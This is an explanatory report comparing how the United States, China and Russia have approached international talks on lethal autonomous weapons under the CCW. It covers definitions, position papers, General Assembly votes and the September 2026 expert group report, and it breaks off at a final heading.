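# The United States, China and Russia on autonomous weapons treaties

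## What the treaty talks are about and how they work

Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) can identify, select and attack a target without a human operator intervening. Since 2014, governments have met in Geneva to discuss whether these weapons need their own international rules. The meetings take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 states party. They produced a set of principles in 2019 and, in September 2026, a detailed list of elements for a possible agreement, but they have not produced a treaty.

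A loitering munition, one example of the weapons at issue, is a drone that carries its own warhead, waits over an area until a target appears, and then dives into it. According to *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an explainer from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), either an operator on the ground or the sensors on board may locate the target. If a crew flies the drone by remote control, a soldier watches the video feed, sees a truck, judges that it belongs to the enemy and steers the drone into it. If the crew instead gives the drone a stored description of an armoured vehicle, launches it towards a stretch of road some kilometres away and has no further contact with it, the software compares whatever passes below with that description and attacks the first match. In that case a human chose the area and the type of target, but the software selected the particular vehicle and the moment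 of attack, and no human checked who was standing nearby.

Autonomy of this sort is older than the current wave of AI and does not depend on it. Landmines go off without an operator, missile defence systems and sentry guns can detect and engage targets automatically, and loitering munitions first appeared in the 1980s. This makes it hard for all sides to define autonomous weapons, because a broad definition includes weapons that armies have owned for decades, while a narrow one may miss the drones that worry people now.

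### The wording of September 2026

For most of the period since 2014, states had no common description of the weapons they were discussing. The CCW's expert group adopted one by consensus on 4 September 2026, in paragraph 25 of its report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3). The legal scholar Aurel Sari quotes and analyses it in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. The text describes a LAWS as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with deadly results, and must do so "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Delegates call this a working characterisation, not a legal definition, and several of its phrases remain in dispute.

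"Operating together" replaced "functionally integrated", which delegations had understood in different ways. The group's Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said that the new words carry the same meaning, but Sari doubts it. Functional integration implied that a component counts as part of the weapon only if the weapon needs it to work, so a weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not count. Components can operate together far more loosely. In a network, one sensor may spot a vehicle, a program elsewhere may confirm it as a target and a third unit may fire, and the combination may change from one strike to the next. This makes it hard to say in advance what the "weapon" is, or which parts of the network a state must review before using it.

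States also disagreed over the words "capable of". India had proposed "designed to", according to the automatic transcript of the session of 31 August in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Ireland objected that wording about design would open a loophole. A government could, for example, describe a drone as designed for remote control even if it had an autonomous mode. Just before adoption, In den Bosch put on record the group's understanding that "capable of" refers to what a system can do, whatever its designers intended and whatever its main function, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September.

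Delegates also disagreed over the reference to loss of life. Humanitarian law protects civilians from injury as well as death, and Panama's delegate asked whether the text would exclude a weapon that causes a civilian to lose a limb. South Korea and Australia still wanted the main sentence to mention lethality because the group's mandate concerns lethal weapons. The compromise pairs that sentence with a sub-paragraph on a system's effects. Supporters read this as covering any weapon that can kill, even when its user only wounds people or destroys objects with it.

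The hardest phrase may be "specific group of targets". A system falls outside the characterisation when the people planning or carrying out an attack have determined the specific target or group of targets. The Chair reads "group" to include a particular formation that personnel have identified, but not a class of objects from which the machine picks. A drone that a crew sends against a tank column it has already spotted would therefore not be a LAWS, but the same drone searching for any tank in the district would be. Ireland and Brazil worried that an operator's assessment of a target becomes more outdated the longer a weapon waits. Czechia had the opposite worry, that the text might cover air defences and vehicle protection systems that must react within seconds. Another sub-paragraph leaves the whole characterisation open to revision, so a treaty negotiation could reopen these questions.

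### The Convention and its consensus rule

The CCW is a framework treaty. Its main text sets out general provisions, and separate protocols contain the rules for particular kinds of weapon. There are five protocols, on subjects such as blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). A protocol on autonomous weapons would be the sixth and would bind only the states that chose to join it.

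In 2013 the parties agreed to hold informal meetings of experts, which took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016. At the end of 2016 the Fifth Review Conference created the Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS (the expert group), which first met in November 2017. Despite its name, the group is open to every party, and observer states, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and campaign groups also attend. The group cannot make law. It holds discussions, drafts texts and reports to the parties, who renew or change its mandate at their annual meetings or at a Review Conference, normally held every five years.

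In the early mandates, the parties asked the group to explore issues. In 2023 they agreed on a mandate to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging ...". This was the group's first three-year mandate, according to a speech by In den Bosch reproduced in the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. In 2024 he put forward a "rolling text", a draft that he revised after each round of comments, and the group spent 30 days in formal meetings between 2024 and 2026. He presented the result at a preparatory meeting in September, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, and listed two recommendations: that the Review Conference in November endorse the elements, and that it decide by consensus how the work would continue.

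A Review Conference can also turn discussion into negotiation. According to Løvold, seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed in October 2026 to hold 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol due at the end. Unlike the earlier mandates, this one would commit the parties to producing a particular legal document by a set date.

By CCW practice, however, a decision passes only if no party objects. Each of the 128 parties can therefore veto a negotiating mandate, a sentence in a report or the report itself. Under this rule, the group was supposed to send recommendations to the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021 but could not agree on any, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Its report the following year was brief and mostly restated existing law. Defenders of the rule say it keeps states with very different armies and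 legal views in the same talks. In den Bosch made that case for the CCW in September, though he had also warned delegates that a consensus report could not simply combine what each of them wanted.

Unlike the CCW, the UN General Assembly and its disarmament committee, the First Committee, decide by majority vote, so no single state can block a resolution. States outside the CCW can vote too. But the resolutions are not binding, even on the governments that vote for them. In resolution 80/57, for example, the General Assembly reaffirmed that states must not use any weapon, autonomous or otherwise, that cannot comply with humanitarian law, and it welcomed the expert group's work. Such votes put governments' positions on record and add political pressure, but making binding law takes a treaty, which states have to consent to.

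### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law, the existing law of armed conflict, covers autonomous weapons as it covers any other. Four of its duties matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take practical steps to check the target, limit the harm and call off the strike if the facts change. The fourth duty, weapons review, applies before any battle. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, obliges its parties to examine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. Turkey, which has not joined that treaty, told the expert group in September that it would conduct reviews only according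 to its own obligations.

Distinction, proportionality and precautions all require judgement about a particular place and time, and an autonomous weapon separates that judgement from the strike. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that an army borrows to move troops and then returns. The bus is a lawful target while the army is using it, but a weapon still searching for it after its return would hit a civilian object. This risk is far lower with a tank or a warship, which is military by nature. Targeting people lawfully is harder still, since a soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender is no longer a lawful target. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which a machine could attack people without a significant risk of violations.

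In 2019 the CCW parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. They affirm that humanitarian law applies in full and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons. They also call on states to review new weapons, assess risks, and guard against accidents and theft, without hampering peaceful technology. The principles do not prohibit any weapon or specify how much human control is enough.

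### Four questions for every government

A state taking a position on LAWS has to decide which systems count, whether existing law is enough, whether to prohibit only the use of certain weapons or also their development, and whether the result should be legally binding. Paragraph 25 partly defines which systems count, with the gaps described above.

Some governments consider existing law adequate because the duties just listed already apply to every weapon, making any machine that cannot comply with them unlawful today. Others are concerned about accountability, because humanitarian law places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines. If software picks the wrong vehicle, the commander may not have foreseen the error and the programmer may never have heard of the attack. In den Bosch told reporters in March 2026, according to ThePrint, that some governments want new rules to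 close what they see as a gap. Governments content with existing law reply that whoever ordered the launch remains responsible. Much of the disagreement is about whether a decision at launch provides enough human judgement for everything the weapon does afterwards.

Governments that want new rules mostly favour a "two-tier" approach. Brazil, speaking for 39 parties at the opening of the August session, described this as prohibiting some types of system and regulating others, according to the United Nations transcript. UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a similar proposal in 2023, to ban systems that function without human control or oversight and cannot comply with humanitarian law, and to regulate all others. The December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) shows how the tiers might look. It would prohibit inherently indiscriminate weapons and the use of any system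 whose effects in an attack the user cannot anticipate and limit. For other systems, it lists controls on the types of target, the duration and area of an operation and the number of attacks, along with testing, training and a means of switching the weapon off.

Most of the prohibitions in the upper tier repeat existing law. The ICRC wanted the text to go further by banning outright autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature. The December draft said that states should restrict the weapons to military objects, but the draft report of July 2026 omitted that limit and had no ban on targeting people. A drone that hunts for infantry could therefore be lawful under the July draft if its user met the remaining conditions, whereas the ICRC's proposal would make it illegal however carefully anyone used it.

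That ban would cover development as well as use. The December draft also had a paragraph asking states to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law, with an exception for training and countermeasures. In den Bosch deleted the paragraph on manufacturing in the last week of the 2026 talks. According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, he did so because some delegations would not accept "shall", which is treaty language, while "should" risked weakening states' existing obligations. A rule on use alone lets armies build and store the weapons and relies on restraint in wartime, but extending it to development means accounting for the civilian uses of much of the technology. The expert group agreed in 2019 that a possible military application is not by itself a reason to restrict research.

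A protocol would bind the states that join it, so a breach would violate international law. Breaking a political declaration or a set of good practices would bring embarrassment at most. According to Digital Watch, the expert group considered all of these options in 2020, along with doing nothing new, and noted that they do not necessarily exclude one another. The phrase "without prejudging its nature" in the 2023 mandate allowed governments on both sides to work on one text, and France and Portugal reminded colleagues in the final week that they were not negotiating a treaty. By the count Løvold cites, about 130 countries have signalled support for a treaty. The Review Conference of November 2026 did not settle whether the result would be legally binding and extended the talks until 2028, as Stanciuc reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026).

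## What the three governments have put in writing

The loitering munition in the earlier example, sent over a road with a stored description of a tank, could also have a radio link that lets its operator call off the attack. This version is an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, and American officials see nothing unlawful in it if its users take care. It falls outside the definition China proposed in 2018, and probably outside Russia's, which leaves out munitions.

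### China

In its December 2016 *Position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference*, China backed a binding protocol on the use of LAWS to "fill the legal gap". It gave two main reasons: the weapons cannot reliably tell soldiers from civilians, and they would make war more frequent by making it cheaper. Better software might solve the first problem, but it would probably make the second worse.

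The delegation's model was the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. That protocol bans states from using laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, or transferring them to anyone. It does not ban developing, building or storing them, and it does not cover the lasers that armies use to measure distances or guide bombs, even if one blinds somebody by accident. Under a similar LAWS protocol, a government could still stockpile the banned weapons, provided it never used or exported them.

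In its next position paper, of April 2018, China listed five characteristics of the weapons it had in mind. The defence analyst Elsa Kania quotes them in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018). The table applies the five characteristics to the drone over the road, with and without its radio link.

| Characteristic | China's description | Drone with abort link | Drone without the link |
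|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | No, the operator can step in | Yes, after launch |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop it once it has started | No | Yes |
| Indiscriminate effect | Kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No, it looks for tanks | No |
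| Evolution | Learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | No, the description is fixed | No |

If all five conditions must hold, the drone falls far short of qualifying, even with its radio link cut. A weapon that did qualify would attack indiscriminately, keep going when its own side tried to stop it, and change in ways its makers had not foreseen. It is hard to think of an army that would want one. Humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so a ban on such weapons would take little away from anyone.

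The 2018 paper did not repeat the request for a treaty. According to Kania, China only urged "full consideration of the applicability of general legal norms" and warned against prejudging the outcome in ways that might slow AI development. Yet on 13 April, a few days after the paper came out, the Chinese delegation told the expert group that it wanted to negotiate and conclude a protocol against fully autonomous weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition of organisations that want a ban, welcomed this the same day and added China to its list of supporters, which then had 26 countries. The delegation stressed that it meant a ban on use only, so the list included a government that wanted to keep development legal. Also on 13 April, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

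Kania reads this as strategic ambiguity. She argues that a ban on such an extreme weapon would be symbolic and would implicitly legitimise everything short of it. She connects it to the Chinese military's idea of legal warfare, which means using international law to restrict an opponent. She also suggests that Beijing may have wanted to put pressure on democracies, where public opinion on "killer robots" matters more.

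A more favourable reading is that Chinese officials described what they actually fear, a machine that escapes its commanders. Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023), in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, find "many shades of grey" in China's approach and trace them to competing practices in its economy, science, defence and diplomacy. Their Chinese interviewees did not regard the definition as narrow, according to the forum post *China's position on autonomous weapons*, which quotes the article. Kania herself lends this reading some support by noting that the Chinese military prizes centralised control and hesitates to give even its human officers much freedom. It therefore has its own reasons to dislike a weapon that nobody can stop. The proposal could be sincere without requiring China to give up anything it wants, so it is difficult to choose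 between the two readings from the text alone.

In August 2022 China made the five characteristics part of a broader proposal. The People's Republic of China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. An acceptable system may be highly autonomous, but it must stay under human control, people must be able to suspend it at any time, and its use must comply with humanitarian law. Each country would decide how to regulate acceptable systems.

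The wording of the unacceptable category is ambiguous. In paragraph 11 China wrote that the basic characteristics "should include but not limited to" the five, which could be read generously as a list of warning signs for others to extend. Paragraph 12 then proposes a legal ban, again on the blinding laser model, for systems "with all of the five characteristics". If a weapon must have every characteristic on the list, adding more would narrow the ban. Gerald Mako's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), a post for the Lieber Institute, a research centre at the US military academy, treats the five as a cumulative test and concludes that China has drawn "a remarkably narrow line". That reading fits paragraph 12 best. The drone without a radio link falls into neither category, since it picks its targets, which keeps it out of the unacceptable one, and nobody can suspend it,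 which keeps it out of the acceptable one.

China has shifted slightly on development. In 2022 it asked countries to show "self-restraint" in research and development, and it repeated the appeal in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025). Neither text proposes making restraint an obligation. In the 2025 statement China also supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", and said states should first seek agreement on a working characterisation and on the scope of the rules. A month later, in its *Working paper* (2025) for the annual CCW meeting, China called the CCW the most appropriate forum and asked the expert group to continue its discussions, but did not mention a ban.

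The expert group's working characterisation of September 2026 is much broader than China's five points, as it can include weapons that are neither unstoppable nor indiscriminate. So one of China's conditions has been partly met. In October Sun Xiaobo, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, told the First Committee that military AI should follow the principles of human control, responsible use, differentiated regulation and inclusive consultation. China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026) reports that Sun insisted weapons "must remain under human control", but it reports no call for treaty talks.

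### The United States

The main American text is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's domestic policy on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The United States explained it at length in a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition expressly includes weapons that an operator can override, so the drone over the road qualifies with or without its radio link. The Phalanx gun and the Aegis system, which have defended American ships against missiles for decades, also qualify. The United States can accept a broad definition because it does not ban the weapons that meet it.

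The directive's central requirement is that a weapon's design must let the people in charge of it exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". "Appropriate" is deliberately flexible. A gun that shoots down incoming missiles may need less human involvement than a weapon that hunts vehicles in a town. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. The Pentagon also requires realistic testing and legal review, and senior officials must approve many new designs before development and again before fielding.

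American officials prefer "judgment" to "control", arguing that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve whatever the computer recommends has full control of the weapon but exercises hardly any judgment. Automation can also help people do what they intend, as when an aircraft's software takes over to stop a pilot from hitting the ground and then returns the controls. The point about the button is a good one, but it also exposes a weakness in the flexible standard. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), by Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, cites reports that Israeli operators in Gaza spent about twenty seconds on each person whom an AI system called Lavender had proposed as a target. Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, because it recommends targets but does not fire at them, yet the case shows how little judgment may remain when a machine works faster than the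 people checking it.

The United States opposes new prohibitions largely on humanitarian grounds. Its 2018 paper for the expert group, *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, gives examples such as munitions that disable themselves and software that helps commanders see where civilians are. In the 2024 submission, it argued that bans could hold back precise "smart" weapons and leave armies using "dumb" ones that endanger more civilians. This argument is persuasive if each smart weapon replaces a dumb one and the number of attacks stays the same. But if the new weapons are cheap enough that armies attack far more often, total harm could rise even as each strike becomes more accurate. China expressed a similar fear in 2016.

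The United States holds that humanitarian law "already provides the applicable framework" and that states should spell out how to apply it. In 2023 it developed and submitted draft articles that try to do this, together with Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Czechia and the three Baltic states had joined by the 2025 version, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025). The articles follow the two-tier pattern. Under them, states must not design autonomous weapons to target civilians, to cause invariably excessive civilian harm, or to carry out attacks for which no commander would be responsible. Anyone relying on an autonomous function must do so in good faith and with due diligence, considering how well it is likely to perform, what the alternatives are and how urgent the situation is.

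These articles are broader than China's proposed ban in one respect, because they govern design as well as use. However, existing law already prohibits most of the designs they forbid. The due diligence test is more useful because it specifies what a commander should weigh before trusting the machine, although it sets no minimum standard of performance.

The United States has preferred non-binding norms for everything beyond existing law. In February 2023 it launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, with ten measures that cover all military uses of AI. The declaration creates no legal duties and is separate from the CCW talks. But early in 2026 the United States, China and Russia all declined to sign a non-binding joint declaration at a summit in Spain on responsible military AI, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

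The directive is now under revision. In February and March 2026 the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract terms against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to the Pentagon about the memorandum's aim to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and warned against shorter testing and weaker human judgement. The deadline was 3 September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, so the 2023 wording may no longer be in force.

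### Russia

Russia's position has hardly changed in nine years. In its first paper to the expert group, in November 2017, Russia named the lack of working samples of these weapons as the main problem in the discussion. The following April, in *Russia's Approaches to the Elaboration of a Working Definition and Basic Functions* (2018), it complained of "speculative discussions divorced from reality", since nobody had a real LAWS or an agreed definition of one. It also insisted that existing systems with a high degree of autonomy should not count as LAWS, and it opposed discussing drones under that heading.

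Together these claims make regulation very hard to start. Under them, it is too early to restrict a weapon that is only an idea, and a weapon already in service is an existing system that falls outside the talks. Russia may not have intended this result, since it did ask for a definition that would allow for future technology. But it has also rejected the most obvious solution, which is to define LAWS by what they do. In 2018 it objected that a definition based on identifying and attacking targets would cover weapons that armies already have.

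In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, Russia defined an autonomous weapon as "a fully autonomous unmanned technical means other than ordnance" intended for combat and support missions without any involvement of an operator. It did not explain why it excluded ordnance. A loitering munition is ordnance on any ordinary reading of the word, so the definition would seem to exclude even one without a radio link.

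Russia saw no convincing reason for "immediate restrictions and bans" or for adapting humanitarian law, and it thought talks even on "rules of behaviour" were premature. It held that the official who assigns the mission and orders the weapon's use is responsible, and that weapons reviews under Article 36 should remain a national matter, with no duty to publish the results. Like the United States, Russia argued that autonomous weapons could spare civilians by reducing human error. It listed the operator's "moral, religious, and ethical attitudes" among the sources of such error, whereas many supporters of a treaty would count a soldier's conscience as a safeguard.

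Russia accepts human control as an important constraint, but it rejects "meaningful human control" as a political phrase with no basis in law and wants each state to choose its own methods. The methods it suggests include limits on the types of target, the duration of an operation and the area it covers, all of which also appear in the expert group's rolling text. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether such limits should be binding, since others want them in a treaty and Russia would leave them to each state. Russia's submission also says that a human operator "or the upper-level control system" could have the power to intervene, and nothing in it requires that system to include a person.

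In its June 2026 paper on military AI in general, the Russian Federation (2026) called the expert group the "optimal platform" for its subject and asked for a new mandate after 2026. It also suggested that the UN Disarmament Commission, which also works by consensus, could take up military AI more broadly. It described the summits on responsible military AI as "destructive", saying that a small circle of states writes standards there and presses them on everyone else. Russia argued that talk of prohibitions is premature until states agree on a "basic language". It dismissed "reliability" as a subjective notion with no legal content, but put greater reliability first in its own list of ways to maintain human control.

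The September characterisation gave states some of the common language that Russia had asked for. But at the Review Conference in November, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold (2026), *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

### What official papers reveal about intentions

A position paper is good evidence of what a government wants on the record and of how it has kept its options open. China's "when the conditions are mature", the Pentagon's "appropriate" and Russia's "discretion of States" all leave the final decision to the national government. Comparing papers with other statements also shows changes. China, for example, left its request for a treaty out of its April 2018 text, then made the request again at the meeting a few days later.

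These documents are much weaker evidence of what armed forces will build or do. Diplomats write most of them, and soldiers may be working from different ideas. Kania found that a 2011 Chinese military dictionary defined an AI weapon as one that automatically pursues, distinguishes and destroys enemy targets, which is far broader than the definition China's diplomats took to Geneva. The drone over the road would easily fit that definition. Article 36 does not require states to publish their weapons reviews, so outsiders cannot check whether a government applies the law as it describes.

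Conduct in war is a better test. In the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), Mako compares Russia's papers with its conduct in Ukraine, where short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025. Some Russian drones trail a fibre-optic cable that keeps the operator in control until impact, and Mako describes crews using them to hunt civilians. This evidence badly weakens Russia's claim that human oversight and existing law are enough protection. It shows less about how Russia would use weapons that choose their own targets, because human operators chose the targets in these attacks.

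Domestic orders are probably a better guide to a government's intentions than anything it sends to Geneva, because officers have to follow them. By that measure, Directive 3000.09 is the most informative American text. The June memorandum shows how quickly a president can order the directive rewritten, without asking any other government.

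## How the three governments have voted and bargained

The Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, was the first since the expert group's creation, and so the first that could have turned the group's discussions into treaty negotiations. The parties extended the discussions instead. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, blames the consensus rule for years of such results. Its *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the main governments to have exploited the rule. This is consistent with what Russia and the United States had written, since both held that existing law was enough.

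### Russia's procedural objections

Russia has also used the consensus rule on procedural matters. A CCW meeting has to adopt an agenda and confirm its rules of procedure before it formally begins, and one objection can stop either. Russia raised procedural objections in 2022, and in November 2024 it forced the parties to hold their whole annual meeting informally. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reports that the Russian delegation would confirm the rules only if the meeting restricted the participation of observers. Varella was writing for Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that had a stake in the dispute because its staff attend as observers.

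In August 2026 Russia let the expert group's final session open formally, but on conditions. According to the United Nations transcript of 31 August, the Russian delegate said his country's agreement to the rules would become "null and void" if non-governmental bodies "politicised" the work or accused states. Campaigners could therefore attend, but a speech about Russian drone attacks on civilians might have given Russia grounds to reopen the whole arrangement.

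This behaviour seems inconsistent with Russia's praise for the CCW, in its papers, as the best place to address autonomous weapons. Both would make sense if Russia values the CCW for the veto it provides.

### Votes in the General Assembly

The First Committee votes on a resolution in the autumn, and the full General Assembly, or plenary, votes on it again, usually in December. The table gives the First Committee votes. Cells marked "not verified" still need to be checked against the UN's country-by-country record.

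| First Committee vote | For–against–abstaining | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | 164–5–8 | For | Abstained | Against |
| 5 November 2024 | 161–3–13 | For | Not verified | Against |
| 6 November 2025 | 156–5–8 | Against | Not verified | Against |
| 2026 | 163 for; rest not verified | Not verified | Not verified | Not verified |

The 2026 figure comes from Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. In the plenary, 152 states voted in favour in 2023 and 166 in 2024, according to the forum post *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. Five countries, including Botswana and Grenada, account for the 2024 rise from 161 votes in committee to 166 in the plenary. Small delegations often miss votes, so a change of five or ten votes between years probably reflects little change in opinion.

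Russia's representative explained its 2023 vote in the committee by saying that the resolution sought to undermine the CCW and its expert group, which Russia called the sole ideal forum (UN press release, *Seventy-eighth Session, 28th Meeting (AM)*, 2023). Russia has taken the same position in its papers before and since.

The United States voted for the first resolution, as *Large majority against killer robots* (2023) reported, and for the second, while telling other governments that it saw no need for a treaty. It could do both because neither resolution committed anyone to negotiate one. In 2025 it voted against that year's resolution, although the position in its papers had not changed.

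The 2025 resolution was not obviously more demanding than the 2024 one. The 2024 resolution had set up talks in New York open to all states, and 96 took part in May 2025. The 2025 resolution merely encouraged "further exchanges", which Stop Killer Robots found disappointing (*156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). It did call on the CCW parties to complete their elements "with a view to future negotiation", which a government opposed to a treaty could object to. But the change of administration in Washington in January 2025 probably explains more of the shift in the American vote. On the same day, the United States opposed two other resolutions, both calling for more scrutiny of the risks of military AI (Klare, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, 2025). One of them passed by 166 votes to 5. The United States therefore seems to be resisting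 UN work on military AI in general, not only a weapons treaty. Its argument in Geneva that existing humanitarian law is sufficient cannot explain the shift, because it was already making that argument when it voted yes.

China's abstention in 2023 is harder to interpret. China had asked for a binding protocol in 2016 and again in 2018, so it might have been expected to support a mild resolution urging states to address the problem. But it wanted the CCW to lead on the subject, and some states saw the General Assembly as a possible rival. Abstaining let China avoid offending either the treaty's supporters or Russia.

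None of these votes committed a government to much, as the American record shows, so 163 votes in favour do not mean that 163 governments would sign a treaty. Far fewer states have said they are ready to negotiate on an actual text. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to start negotiations in the CCW on the basis of the rolling text. A year later more than 70 states had backed that step, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring team of Stop Killer Robots. Campaigners also use a figure of about 130, which covers support for a treaty in general and includes states outside the CCW. Brazil's group for the August 2026 session did not include the United States, China or Russia, but it did include France, Germany and Pakistan, so support was not confined to countries with small armies.

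### September 2026: what the last week removed

The expert group began its final week on 31 August by discussing the working characterisation of LAWS. All three governments wanted it to mention lethality more prominently. The United States suggested "with lethal force". Russia wanted the main sentence to refer to causing a person's death, because otherwise the characterisation would cover attacks that only damaged infrastructure. China wanted the wording to cover systems "designed to be used to kill people" and capable of doing so. China's version would have been the narrowest, since it depended on what the makers intended as well as on what the weapon could do.

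China also asked the group to delete a sentence under which a weapon could still count as a LAWS even if a human had designed it, programmed it or chosen a set of potential targets for it. China's delegate called the sentence vague and feared that it would cover ordinary missiles. But deleting it would have had a much wider effect. For example, the owner of a drone that flies over a road with a stored description of a tank could have argued that the drone was not autonomous, because the technician who loaded the description had already intervened. Pakistan's delegate had called the same sentence "the heart of the paragraph" earlier that morning. The Chair, In den Bosch, answered China by warning strongly against removing parts of the text, and said he was hesitant about "designed to".

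China's requests match its papers, which have defined the weapons narrowly since 2018. But its delegate accepted the paragraph's general structure and warned that too narrow a scope would create loopholes.

Russia was more accommodating on scope than its papers suggest. It insisted that the characterisation cover systems whose sensors, command links and weapons sit in separate units, but it accepted the sentence that China wanted to delete and asked for only a small wording change elsewhere in the sub-paragraph. Russia also wanted to remove the heading that made the "set of elements" a separate subsection. It argued that this subsection did not correspond to the group's mandate, although the mandate was to formulate such a set. Without a separate subsection, others would have found it harder to lift the elements out of the report and present them as a draft treaty.

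On the morning of 3 September, In den Bosch circulated a revised draft that omitted the paragraph on manufacturing and transfer. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia called it a step in the right direction that needed "fine-tuning". The American delegate used three tests that Switzerland had just proposed: whether the text was legally sound, whether it kept both prohibitions and regulations, and whether it gave a robust basis for further work. He said the draft seemed to do well on the second and third, and he described the remaining task of stating the law accurately as "a technical exercise". China did not speak before the lunch break. Switzerland and Brazil warned that they could not accept much more dilution, and Armenia welcomed the safeguards on reliability and bias that were still in the text.

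The Chair then sent the paragraphs on human judgement and control to an informal meeting that evening. By the time the group adopted its report the next day, much more text had been removed. The Washington Post reported on 26 September that American and Russian diplomats had secured the removal of wording on predictability and reliability, ethical considerations and human review of targets. Another United Nations transcript records statements at a preparatory meeting the following week that support parts of that account and identify further omissions.

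| Element in the drafts or discussions | In the adopted report | Who described the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement and control as a general requirement | Kept | In den Bosch, Italy, United States |
| Predictability and reliability | Removed | Washington Post |
| Ethical considerations | Removed | Washington Post, Panama |
| Human review of targets | Removed | Washington Post |
| Practical guidance on applying judgement and control | Gaps remained | Panama |
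| Legal review of weapons after modification | Left out | France, United States |
| Limits on a system changing its own mission parameters | Left out | France |
| Technical detail on testing and evaluation | Left out | France |

The group kept the general principle but dropped much of the detail that would have let outsiders judge whether an army was following it. A commander can claim to have exercised human judgement over almost any attack. That claim is harder to make if the rules also require that a person review the target or that the weapon behave predictably.

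The removal of "reliability" closely matches Russia's papers, since Russia had dismissed the word in June as a subjective notion. The American position is harder to explain, because the Pentagon's directive and the draft articles that the United States sponsored both address how well a weapon performs. American diplomats were therefore resisting, in an international text, the kind of standard that their government had applied at home. The two positions are consistent if the United States objects to other states defining the standard.

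Austria complained that important paragraphs had been deleted and that a few delegations had brought in "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. The United States said the group had run out of time on several topics. Both accounts may be partly right. No public transcript covers the evening meeting, so the claim about who asked for which deletion rests on the Washington Post's reporting.

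At the preparatory meeting, the three governments also said what they wanted next. Russia hoped that the expert group would get a new mandate and "remain a forum for discussions", and repeated that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. The United States asked for a mandate of several years with more sessions, specialist subgroups, and voluntary exchanges about how armies apply the law. China spoke for less than a minute. It supported the "continuous development of rules" within the CCW and expected "consensus-based negotiations" at the Review Conference, by which it meant negotiations on the next mandate, not on a treaty. China's statement was more supportive of new rules than Russia's but, like China's papers, made no commitments.

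### November 2026: from "negotiate" to "elaborate"

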